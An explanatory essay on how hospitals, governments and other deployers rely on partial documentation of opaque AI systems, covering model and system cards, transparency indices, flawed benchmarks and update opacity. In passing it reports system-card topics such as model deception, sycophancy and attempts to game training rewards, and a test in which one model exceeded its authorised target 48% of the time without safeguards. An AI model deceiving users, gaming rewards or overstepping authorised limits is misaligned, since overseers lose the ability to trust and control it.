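# How opaque AI systems come to be trusted on the strength of partial descriptions

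## What is hidden from the people who deploy an AI system?

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) did not build it. A hospital, a bank or a city government buys a finished product or rents access to one, and most of what it knows about the product comes from documents written by others, such as test reports, summaries of intended use, instructions and certificates. The officials who approve these products rely on much the same documents. Trust in an AI system therefore rests largely on descriptions of it, which are always incomplete.

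Public agencies in the United States can know very little about the AI systems they buy. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments buy most of their AI systems from private vendors and decide whether to adopt them based largely on what those vendors tell them. It cites Brauneis and Goodman's earlier study of open-records requests to forty-two agencies. The agencies consistently lacked basic facts, such as what data a system had learned from or which inputs it used to reach a decision.

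From here on, a developer is an organisation that builds an AI model or system. A deployer takes a system built wholly or partly by others and puts it to use under its own authority. A reviewer, such as a regulator, auditor, procurement officer, outside evaluator or safety board, judges a system on behalf of other people. A user is the person who uses the system directly, who seldom chose it and may never see its documentation.

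Any document that tells a deployer or reviewer what a system is and how it behaves is a system description. The common kinds are these:

- A model card is a structured summary of a trained model's intended uses, test results and limits.
- A system card is a longer report on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards, which the developer usually issues at release.
- Instructions for use set out what the product is for, who may operate it and under what conditions.
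- A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.
- An audit report records what an examiner checked and found.
- An AI FactSheet holds a vendor's answers to a buyer's standard questions. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, uses one with 23 open-ended questions.
- A bill of materials lists the components that went into a system.

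### A hospital buys a triage assistant

Suppose a hospital buys a triage assistant for its emergency department from a vendor. A nurse types in the patient's age, complaint and vital signs, and the assistant proposes an urgency level with a short explanation. The vendor built the assistant around a language model (the kind of AI that produces text by predicting it piece by piece), which it rents from the large AI company that trained it, the model developer. The hospital is the deployer, its safety board is the reviewer, the nurse is the user, and the vendor and the AI company are both developers. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, work through a similar purchase, a chatbot that advises a hospital's doctors, to list the many people and organizations whose choices affect the answer on the screen.

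The first thing hidden from the people who deploy an AI system is its training data, the large body of text from which the model learned, much of it from the web. Training produces the weights, billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Later training, for instance on human ratings of answers or on medical text, adjusts those weights. It affects both the medical information the model can provide and the topics it refuses to discuss.

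The vendor then writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the nurse's input. A single instruction, such as to choose the more urgent level when in doubt, could change how long many patients wait. Filters are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and a badly set filter might block a question about an overdose. Routing software decides which of several models answers. Tools let the model take actions such as opening a patient's record or calculating a risk score. Retrieval finds passages in a store of documents, here the hospital's triage protocol, and adds them to the model's input. Finally, the hospital's own settings determine which fields of the record the assistant may read, which protocol it consults, and when it raises an alert.

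When the model runs on the model developer's servers, the knowledge of these layers divides up roughly as follows, though contracts vary.

| Layer | Can the model developer see it? | Can the vendor? | Can the hospital? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Mostly | No | No |
| Weights | Yes | No | No |
| Later training | Its own | Its own, if it did any | No |
| System prompt | Not as a rule | Yes | Only if the vendor shares it |
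| Filters | Its own | Its own | Only by their effects |
| Routing | Its own | Its own | Only if the screen shows it |
| Tools | No | Yes | The records they open |
| Retrieval | No | Yes | The documents, but not which passage the software picked |
| Hospital's settings | No | Usually | Yes |

No one involved knows everything about the system, and the hospital may not even know how many parts it has. Sheh and Geappen point out that an outsider often cannot tell whether what a company calls its "model" is one trained network or an assembly of parts, some of them programmed by hand. In their example, a chatbot ordinarily sends certain inputs to a specialised medical model, but silently falls back to a general one when that model is unavailable. A doctor would have no reason to suspect the change. The hospital could forbid the silent switch and require a visible notice, but only if it knew that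 there were two models.

A vendor that says nothing about training data is sometimes holding something back, but it may also not have the information. A company that rents its model can disclose only what the model's developer has told it. The vendors whom Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed described limits on both their ability and their willingness to disclose, and some FactSheet answers passed responsibility to third parties.

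The hospital could partly get round this by running an *open-weight* model itself, meaning one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes a hospital installation of this kind, which gives the institution the weights and keeps clinical text under its control. The installation still depended on outside software components and model-loading code, though, and a hospital can have the weights without knowing where they came from. According to *Fully Open Meditron* (2026), most "open" medical language models come with weights only; their makers withhold the sources of the training data, how they prepared it and the procedure that turned a general model into a medical one. The Meditron team built a pipeline that releases all of this, but a fully open model cannot learn from proprietary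 clinical records or restricted datasets. They also assess openness separately for the base model and the medical adaptation, which is sensible because a buyer can easily have one without the other.

### What it means for a system to be opaque

The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t when X does not know all the epistemically relevant elements of the process at t. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) In the stronger form, a process is *essentially* opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all those elements.

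The definition is relative to a particular agent and time. The triage assistant can be more opaque to the hospital than to the vendor, and it can become less opaque to the hospital if the vendor answers some questions. The definition is also very strict, since one missing element is enough to make a system opaque, though Humphreys remarks that readers can construct their own definitions of partial and full opacity. It does not specify which elements are relevant. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof, in which one reader needs a certain step as part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to count.

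An AI system is opaque to a deployer who does not know all the facts about the system that bear on whether to rely on it. The deployer's decision makes it clear enough which facts those are. For example, whether anyone tested the assistant on children is relevant to a hospital only if it admits children.

A reader of *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) objected that its account makes everything opaque, since he did not know how his refrigerator, phone or mountain bike worked either. Schliesser answered that opacity is relative to the responsible agent, so it depends on circumstances. Another reader gave what seems a better answer, that the owner's ignorance hardly matters as long as some expert can trace a failure to its cause, as a dairy expert can with a spoiled batch of milk. This answers the objection for a refrigerator but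 helps less with a language model, because on Schliesser's account the engineers cannot survey the steps to an output in real time either, and it is far from obvious that they always could afterwards.

In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif finds that the literature treats opacity both as a property of the machine and as a feature of people's situations. He favors the second usage, in which opacity is a relation between specific agents and specific processes in a specific context. He argues that even essential opacity is not a fixed property of the machine, because it is essential to the extent that the agent has no realistic means of getting past the constraints.

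Greif separates two ways the machine itself still contributes to the opacity. The first is complexity, meaning that there are too many interacting parts to follow. The second, which he calls universality, is that a computer uses the same few elementary operations to model the weather, a heart or a sentence, so the operations by themselves don't show what they represent. He compares them to the letters of an alphabet, and the parts of an ordinary scientific model to brushstrokes in a picture, each of which may already depict something. An engineer could therefore trace all the arithmetic inside the triage assistant, and so know how the model works, without knowing what it represents, such as whether it treats "tightness in the chest" as a sign of heart trouble or of panic. *Seeing without knowing*, an essay on algorithmic accountability, similarly criticizes the habit of equating seeing a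 system with knowing how it works.

The relational view is more useful to deployers because it lets them ask who lacks which fact and who could supply it, instead of whether the system is a black box, a question with no practical answer.

### What a document could supply

Some of the facts hidden from the people who deploy an AI system would fit on a page. In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity in machine learning, and documentation helps with some of them much more than others.

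Opacity that comes from secrecy is easy to fix, at least in principle, because somebody knows the hidden fact and could disclose it, given a reason to. For example, a vendor may keep its system prompt from competitors, and a model developer may not disclose its training data. Kuehnert and colleagues quote another example from a FactSheet, which describes a dataset as "collected with proprietary methods".

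Lack of technical skill can keep deployers from understanding a fact even when the vendor has disclosed it. For example, the vendor might report how often the assistant catches the most urgent cases at a given alert threshold, but the hospital's safety board might have nobody who can tell whether the figure is good. In the interviews by Kuehnert and colleagues, vendors and agencies both acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed disclosures. A document written for readers without that expertise would help, as would hiring someone who has it.

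Deployers also can't see why a model produced a particular output, because of its scale and the mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and the way people reason. Even if the developer handed over every weight, nobody could tell from them why the model classified a sixty-year-old man with jaw pain as "not urgent". Documentation can't fill this gap, because no author has the explanation.

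Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside secrecy and lack of skill and considers only opacity that affects skilled people. She distinguishes three things they might know, and argues that they can know any one of them without knowing the others.

*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. A nurse could read the rules of an old-fashioned triage program, such as a pulse rate above which a patient moves up a level. A language model involves at least two algorithms. The developer's engineers know the one that guided training and can describe it in a system card, but nobody wrote the one that the model learned.

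*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. The vendor can have this knowledge for the software it wrote itself, such as its router and filters, and could share a diagram. Even with ordinary code, a good specification doesn't guarantee that the code follows it correctly. Creel describes cosmologists who ran the same function in two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that their field had not known about. The problem is worse with a large neural network, because one can trace how every unit responded and still not know how much each contributed to the result.

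*Run transparency* is knowledge of one particular run, including the hardware and the input data. Creel's example is a telescope on a balloon, where cosmic rays flip bits in the machine and corrupt the data. Reading the code would not reveal this. At the hospital, run transparency would mean knowing which model answered about the man with jaw pain at three in the morning, which passage of the protocol the system retrieved, and whether a filter cut anything. A log could record these details, but a document written before the purchase could not, because the run had not happened yet.

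Creel also criticizes Humphreys's earlier work, which tied transparency to the possibility of going through a process step by step. Creel objects that a complete check could take longer than a human lifetime, and that following one path from input to output reveals little about the rest of the system. The easiest path to follow might be the one that ends at once in an error message. The same objection applies to a worked example in a vendor's brochure, with a sample patient and a sensible answer, because it follows only one path.

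Together, the two classifications sort the facts about the triage assistant by who could write them down. Somebody already knows the system prompt, the fallback rule and the make-up of the test population. Nobody yet knows how the assistant performs on this hospital's patients, but a trial would show it. Nobody can currently state the rule that the model learned. People can document only what they know, so better paperwork can supply the facts that somebody already knows and the results of a trial once someone has run it.

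The model developer's ignorance extends well beyond the learned rule. A web-scale dataset, Sheh and Geappen explain, may be no more than a list of links to pages that other people host, and those people can change or delete the pages after someone has drawn up the list. Nor has the model developer seen the hospital's protocol, its patients or its records. Sheh and Geappen warn that systems which consult live data often need cleaner data than people do. A nurse who sees a birth date of 1 January 1900 knows that someone left the field blank, whereas the assistant may reason about a very old patient. The vendor and the model developer could each describe their own part accurately and this failure would appear in neither description, since it arises only when the parts meet. (An update to any part can also turn a known fact back into an unknown one.)

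It may still be reasonable for the hospital to rely on the assistant, since people rely on many things they cannot inspect, including other people's expertise.

### Narrow descriptions

Suppose the vendor's model card truthfully states that, in a test on 4,000 adult visits, the assistant chose the same urgency level as a senior nurse 92% of the time. The card does not mention that the test included no children, or that the specialised medical model was available throughout, so the test never used the general fallback model. A narrow description like this one is true of a part, a version or a test setting of a system but does not say what it leaves out.

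Anyone with access to the test records could catch a false claim that a test included children, but a vague description makes no claim definite enough to check. Kuehnert and colleagues found many vague descriptions when they scored 39 completed FactSheets. Of these, 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a metric without giving a number. One vendor promised "high accuracy". To check that claim, a deployer would need to know how high the accuracy was, how it was measured and on whose data.

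The vendor's 92% figure would pass both tests, because the records confirm it and it is specific. The board can find what is wrong with it only by thinking of something the description leaves out.

Real descriptions are often definite in some respects and vague or narrow in others. One FactSheet reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which gives a definite score but is vague about the data behind it. Another vendor, invited to describe its system's performance, cited a 70 to 90 percent reduction in the time it takes to write a report. That figure is definite and may well be true, but it covers only speed and leaves out errors.

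A description can be partial without being narrow. If the card added that nobody had tested the assistant on patients under sixteen, it would cover no more of the system than before, but the board would know that the evidence didn't extend to those patients. A narrow description doesn't imply bad faith either. Perhaps the vendor ran its test at a hospital that admits only adults, and the question of children never came up.

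Suppose the board reads the card and approves the assistant for the whole emergency department. It may have done so because no member thought about children. Psychologists call this omission neglect, the failure to adjust a judgment for relevant information that is missing. Or a member may have wondered about a fallback model, found no mention of one and concluded that there was none. This is inference from silence, which means concluding that a system lacks something because its description doesn't mention it. Such an inference is sometimes sound.

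Either way, the board had taken on epistemic risk before any patient came to harm. This is the risk of holding a false or unjustified belief about a system it relies on. The board wants calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's reliability in each use. For this assistant, that might mean trusting it a good deal with an adult on an ordinary afternoon, and much less with a feverish two-year-old on a night when the medical model is down.

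## What do the standard documents cover, and what do they leave out?

The original design for model cards had a place to record that the vendor's test included no children, a fact the hospital's safety board missed. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a record of one to two pages with every trained model. The card would list the factors likely to affect performance and the factors the test measured, and explain any difference between the two lists. A triage vendor that filled it in honestly would have written that a patient's age was likely to affect performance and that it had tested the model only on adults.

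### The original template

The template has nine sections. The first two identify the model and its developer, and list the intended users, the intended uses, and the uses the developer rules out. The third contains the two lists of factors. The rest cover the metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats, where the author can name groups missing from the test.

Mitchell and colleagues emphasize the results most. They want figures for each group and for combinations of groups, because an average can hide a failure that affects only a few people. They point to car crash tests, where dummies with typically female bodies came into use only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

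Their worked example is a card for software that detects smiles in photographs. The software's reports of a smile were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The card lists race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as factors that could matter, then explains that the test measured only age and gender because no public set of smiling faces had labels for the rest. Readers can therefore see what the test left out. However, the card recommends the software particularly for "younger audiences" without giving a separate result for children. The test photographs show celebrities, whom annotators had sorted into young and old. The template helps only with factors that the card's writer thinks of, and even its designers missed some.

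The template is more lenient about training data. Mitchell and colleagues accept that this data may be proprietary or covered by a confidentiality agreement, and in those cases they ask only for basic facts, such as how the data divides among groups. They also warned that a card's quality depends on its author's integrity, and that cards were unlikely, at least in the near term, to be standardised well enough to prevent misleading results. They recommended using cards with other tools, such as outside audits and adversarial testing.

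### From model cards to system cards

A model card describes one trained network, which is only one layer of the triage assistant. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare a model to an engine, which goes nowhere without a car. They credit Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises from how data, model and product interact. They work for Red Hat, a software company, and are promoting their own card format, but the argument holds for the hospital, because even a flawless card for the language model would not mention the document store from which the assistant retrieves its protocol.

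Companies have since used the name "system card" for different kinds of documents. Meta's 22 system cards explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. OpenAI's and Anthropic's are technical reports on what a new model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. Microsoft publishes similar material as "Transparency Notes", and Google mostly publishes model cards.

The reports from OpenAI and Anthropic are by far the most detailed of these on safety. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) reviewed the documentation of five leading models and found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5 covered test attacks by several outside organisations, biological and cybersecurity risks, deception, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic's report on Claude 4.5 added studies of the model's internal workings, its attempts to game its training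 rewards, and its welfare. Most of these topics concern what the model might do in any setting. A hospital needs some of this information, but it also needs to know how well a specific product built on the model does a specific job.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of all four also make the underlying model, so they can test the whole system. The card for ChatGPT Agent covers compliance with usage rules, attempts to persuade the system to ignore its safeguards, invented facts, fairness, weapons-related and cyber risks, and autonomy.

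The triage vendor is more like HubSpot, whose Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot lists its compliance certificates and reports that an outside firm tried to break into the product, but gives neither the method nor the results. A hospital could therefore have a long and careful system card for the model inside its assistant, valid security certificates for the vendor, and no test of the assistant itself. The missing test is easy to overlook because the system card and the certificates are real and both concern safety. Staufer and colleagues argue that safety-critical behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model, so testing the model alone cannot show whether the agent is safe.

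### How complete the documents are

Most of the evidence on completeness comes from studies that check documents against a list of topics. The largest, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It covered 74,970 models that developers had shared by October 2022 on Hugging Face, the main public site for doing so. Only 32,111 of them, about 43%, had a model card, though these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then searched the cards for keywords that marked each standard section.

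| Section of the card | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Authors were far more likely to write about how they built a model than about how well it worked or where it failed. Liang and colleagues found that only 26.9% of evaluation sections discussed results, or about 4% of all cards. The keyword search probably missed some material, since authors choose their own section names. More recently, Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names across the cards they examined, with information about usage alone appearing under 97 of them.

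Longer cards were better, but length is a weak guide to coverage. The cards of the 100 most popular models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards, and they more often discussed limits. However, 89.2% of their limitations sections contained disclaimers, compared with 11.6% across all cards. A disclaimer such as "not intended for production" protects the author, but a deployer learns almost nothing from it about what would go wrong in production.

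*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) sets a more demanding standard, a list of 43 things that a model's documentation should explain, such as how the developer tested for bias or how a person can override a prediction. The researchers compiled the list from ethics guidelines, documentation frameworks and model cards. They then read five cards that earlier studies had praised and five for models then popular on Hugging Face. Together, the praised cards covered 13 of the 43 requirements and the popular ones 11, counting a requirement as covered if any one of the five cards addressed it. All ten cards described the quality of data, training or results, but none explained how to interpret a prediction or discussed trade-offs such as accuracy against fairness.

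Ten cards is a small sample, and it is debatable whether a short card should cover all 43 questions in the current guidelines. It may matter more that the original template covers only 20 of them. An author could complete every section that Mitchell and colleagues proposed and still leave more than half of the questions unanswered.

Larger companies disclose more, but unevenly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 40.69, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney both at 14. On average, companies satisfied 9.2 of the 34 indicators about the resources behind a model (such as data and computing power), 13.8 of the 30 about the model and its release, and 17.8 of the 36 about its use after release. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each satisfied at most three of the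 resource indicators.

The average had been 58 a year earlier, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has got worse. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because they had replaced many of the indicators with stricter ones, added companies, and compiled reports for six companies that did not submit their own. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used to build its model and the resulting carbon emissions in 2024, but not in 2025. Fewer companies also submitted reports, with fourteen doing so in 2024 and seven of the 23 that the researchers approached in 2025.

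Public information about the agents looks weakest on safety. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 facts about each of 30 agents, including eight about safety, testing and social impact. They found nothing public for 135 of the resulting 240 safety entries. The share of missing entries was 44% for chat products, 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 66% for business platforms, which a hospital or bank would be most likely to buy. Developers disclosed no results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, whereas they published scores for the abilities of nine.

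These figures count only public information, so a paying customer may well learn more under a confidentiality agreement. They also depend on who does the searching. Wan and colleagues had a team of experts and a software agent search separately for information on the six companies that had submitted no report. On average, the software found material the experts had missed for 13 of the 100 indicators per company, and the experts found material the software had missed for eight. If specialists miss that much, a hospital's procurement officer will probably miss more. To deal with this problem, Staufer and colleagues write "none found" where they found nothing and "none" only where they could confirm that a feature didn't exist, a distinction few system descriptions make.

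A completeness score also depends heavily on the checklist used. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI's documentation at around 80%, although Wan and colleagues had given the company 14 out of 100. The two teams assessed different models and asked different questions. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the marks to safety tests and severe risks and 15% to data, so a company that wrote at length about its model's refusals could score well without disclosing its training data. Three language models did their marking by majority vote, and their published table of weights has 36 items, while the text mentions 23. Wan and colleagues' scores, which two people assigned independently and then discussed with the companies, deserve more confidence. But a hospital can't learn from either score whether the documentation contains the facts it needs.

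### What a test score leaves out

Many of the facts in a card are test scores, and a score can be accurate without measuring what its label suggests. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of programming ability.

The test uses real faults that programmers had reported and fixed in 12 open-source projects. For each fault, the model receives the report and the faulty code and writes a change. A computer then runs two sets of checks that are hidden from the model. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed, and the other tests whether the change has broken anything else. The score is the percentage of faults for which every check passes.

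The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had known defects, and in 2024 OpenAI tried to remove them. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company kept 500. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on an audit of the 138 of those 500 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each one, and the audit found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Some checks required details that the problem description never mentioned.

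That makes at least 82 faulty problems, or about 16% of the full set. OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model kept failing, and faulty checks are one reason a strong model would fail, so the audit doesn't imply that 59.4% of the whole test is faulty. The company also had little motive to exaggerate the errors, because it had curated the set itself.

OpenAI found a second defect, which inflates scores. The projects are public, and developers train models on public code. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original programmer's fix for at least some problems, so part of a high score may reflect memory. A card that reports 80% on this test might therefore understate the model's ability because of the faulty checks, or overstate it because of the memorised answers, and the score alone doesn't show which error is larger.

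To judge the second error, a reader would need to know how much of the test was in the training data, which none of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored adequately discloses. A deployer can't avoid the problem by switching to a newer test, either. OpenAI recommended one called SWE-bench Pro, but NeuronFeed's news summary *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that the company later found serious faults in about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks.

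The triage vendor's 92% has the same weaknesses. It measures agreement with a senior nurse, who is sometimes wrong, so some of the assistant's "errors" may have been correct and some of its "successes" may have been mistakes the nurse also made. If the test cases came from published teaching material, the language model may have been trained on them. The figure is also an average, which can conceal systematic errors in a subgroup. The original template was supposed to prevent this, but Liang and colleagues noticed that the evaluation sections they read tended to report one overall number.

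### What the law requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to come with instructions for use. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The instructions must give the system's intended purpose, the accuracy its provider measured, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, human oversight measures and, where appropriate, performance for the specific groups the system will be used on. A vendor following this article could hardly leave out the children. But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and until August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

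The Act also requires a much fuller technical file, which Annex IV describes and which Mamirov and colleagues used as one of their baselines. The provider keeps that file for the authorities, and the deployer receives only the instructions. Developers of general-purpose models already have separate duties. They must give the companies that build on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, and they must publish a summary of the content used in training. The information about abilities and limits would help the vendor of the triage assistant more directly than it would help the hospital.

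American law is patchier. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, and another California law requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. In health care, a 2024 federal rule required makers of certified health-record software to let users see 31 "source attributes" of the predictive tools they supply, including the intended patient population and the results of validation. In December 2025 the federal health department proposed to remove that requirement.

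### Reasons for leaving things out

Developers have good reasons for some of these gaps. An exact description of a safety filter helps people get around it. Disclosing training data can reveal trade secrets and expose a company to lawsuits. Wan and colleagues note that copyright suits discourage disclosure, and that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. They suggest that companies also regard their computing resources as a competitive advantage. Mitchell and colleagues did not intend model cards to make companies reveal proprietary techniques.

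Cost also matters, though perhaps more for the work behind the documentation than for the writing. Mamirov and colleagues point out that thorough documentation needs staff for safety tests and data records, and that the relevant facts are spread across engineers, safety teams and communications teams who may seldom talk to one another. By contrast, when Liang and colleagues wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, each card took about 40 minutes. A small developer can spare that time but may not have the money for a trial on children.

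Readability is another reason to leave things out. The list of things a test didn't cover is endless, so any document has to be selective, and a safety board might not finish reading a very long document. A short card may do more good than a long one if a nurse manager is more likely to read it.

IBM satisfied all 34 indicators about resources, which Wan and colleagues take as a sign that companies choose their level of openness. That is partly fair, but IBM's example doesn't show that a company at the technical frontier could be as open without losing more, since its rivals would have more to gain from its secrets. A stronger objection to these reasons is that most of them justify withholding a fact but not hiding that it has been withheld. A competitor learns very little from the sentence "we did not test this on patients under sixteen". A developer could likewise report how far its test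 questions overlap with its training data without publishing the data.

Some rules already work this way. Wan and colleagues now generally award a point to a developer that admits it lacks a piece of information and names the company that holds it. California's frontier model law lets developers black out passages to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Under this approach, the triage vendor would admit that the model's developer has not disclosed the training data.

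### Cards drafted by language models

Software has written parts of model cards for some time. Liang and colleagues found 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, and a model-building tool had apparently filled in 542 of those sections from a template. This was a modest gain, because the tool had measured emissions that the cards' authors would probably not have bothered to measure.

Language models can now draft the whole card, which is riskier. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well they do this, using 2,541 sets of documents, each consisting of a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page about the same model or dataset. Three small language models drafted cards from all of this material, and a larger one merged and corrected the drafts to produce a reference card. The researchers then gave other language models only the paper and compared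 the resulting cards with the reference.

Zhang and colleagues measured a draft card's completeness as the share of the reference card's filled fields that the draft also filled. A draft with text in 15 of the reference's 20 filled fields would score 75%, whether or not the text was true. A separate panel of language models judged the quality of the content. They report a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source, as one would expect when a paper lacks some of the facts a card requires. The system has to either leave those fields empty or fill them with plausible text that the paper doesn't support.

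The empty field is much better for a deployer, because it shows that somebody still has to ask for the information. The reference cards have a related problem, since language models wrote them too. However, human reviewers rated a sample of 100 and preferred the edited versions to the raw drafts. The three models that drafted the cards agreed closely on some fields, including ethical considerations, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mostly to a shortage of evidence in the sources.

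## Does the document describe the system that is running?

A vendor could fill in every field of its card truthfully and still mislead the hospital if the assistant the nurses use differs from the one the vendor tested. The vendor may have used different settings, tested the assistant before an update, or tested it on patients unlike the hospital's.

### One model with two scores

On the same day in September 2026, OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra received scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same test, ARC-AGI-3. The test consists of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. To play, the model needs a harness, a program that shows it the game, carries out its moves and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see.

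ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, reports results from two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize tried both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

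| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores used different reasoning effort settings as well as different harnesses, but the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than in its best Standard harness run.

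OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already offered an explanation, based on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to figure out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own later runs with Astra also showed a large effect.

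A model's score thus applies only to a particular harness and level of effort. Both of Astra's scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with its own company's tools. People who repeat the scores tend to leave out which harness was used. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, used scores from different harnesses, and TNW admits that its own coverage made the same mistake. In the Standard harness alone, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

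A deployer should care most about the score from the configuration closest to its own. OpenAI recommends running evaluations with the settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, because these match real use. That is good advice for people who use those products, but the triage vendor writes its own harness. If that harness discards the model's reasoning between the nurse's entries, the lower score may be the better guide.

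Safeguards are part of the configuration too. Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards, so a finding about which requests the model refuses may hold for only one of the two products. When OpenAI announced Astra, it reported a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra never did. The 48% describes a configuration that ordinary customers don't get, and OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether Astra had its own safeguards on.

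### After an update

Documents also go out of date when developers update the models they describe. Developers do this partly because a model can start to perform worse when conditions change, for example when a hospital replaces its record software or a different population moves into the area.

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, argues that updates create a problem of their own, which he calls *update opacity*: experts inspecting a model cannot say why its current version gives a different output from a previous version for the same input. A nurse might enter the same complaint and vital signs in March and in May, and get "urgent" the first time and "not urgent" the second. She can't assume that the May answer is better, because an update can improve a model's average performance and still make it worse for some patients.

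Experienced users are most at risk from an update, because they have learned when to rely on the system and the update can make what they learned false. Hatherley cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which the joint performance of people and software dropped after an update and recovered only as people adjusted.

One could object that doctors' opinions and clinical guidelines also change. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about a change of mind, and that one model affects far more decisions than one doctor. The first reply seems weaker for guidelines, since a doctor who reads a revised guideline often can't question the people who wrote it.

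Bansal and colleagues measure how much an update disrupts with a *compatibility score*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old triage assistant was right about 920 of 1,000 test patients and the new one is right about 940. If the new one is right about only 870 of the original 920, the compatibility score is 870/920, or about 95%. Accuracy has risen by two percentage points, but the assistant is now wrong about 50 patients it used to get right. A model card that reports 94% accuracy in place of 92% would be correct, but nurses reading it would not learn about these new errors.

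The card may not change after an update, because developers often neglect to revise documentation. Hatherley considers "update cards", which would list what had changed in a model's performance, training data and known limits. He doubts that developers could keep these cards current for a system that changes every other day, or that busy users would benefit from reading them. The cards also wouldn't explain why the model's answer about a particular patient had changed, because they would describe only its general characteristics.

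### Which changes to disclose

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) proposes that providers disclose an update only when its effects exceed a threshold. Users would stop reading the notices if providers announced every change, but with no notices they would go on relying on habits that no longer fit the updated system. Banning updates would leave the system to decay.

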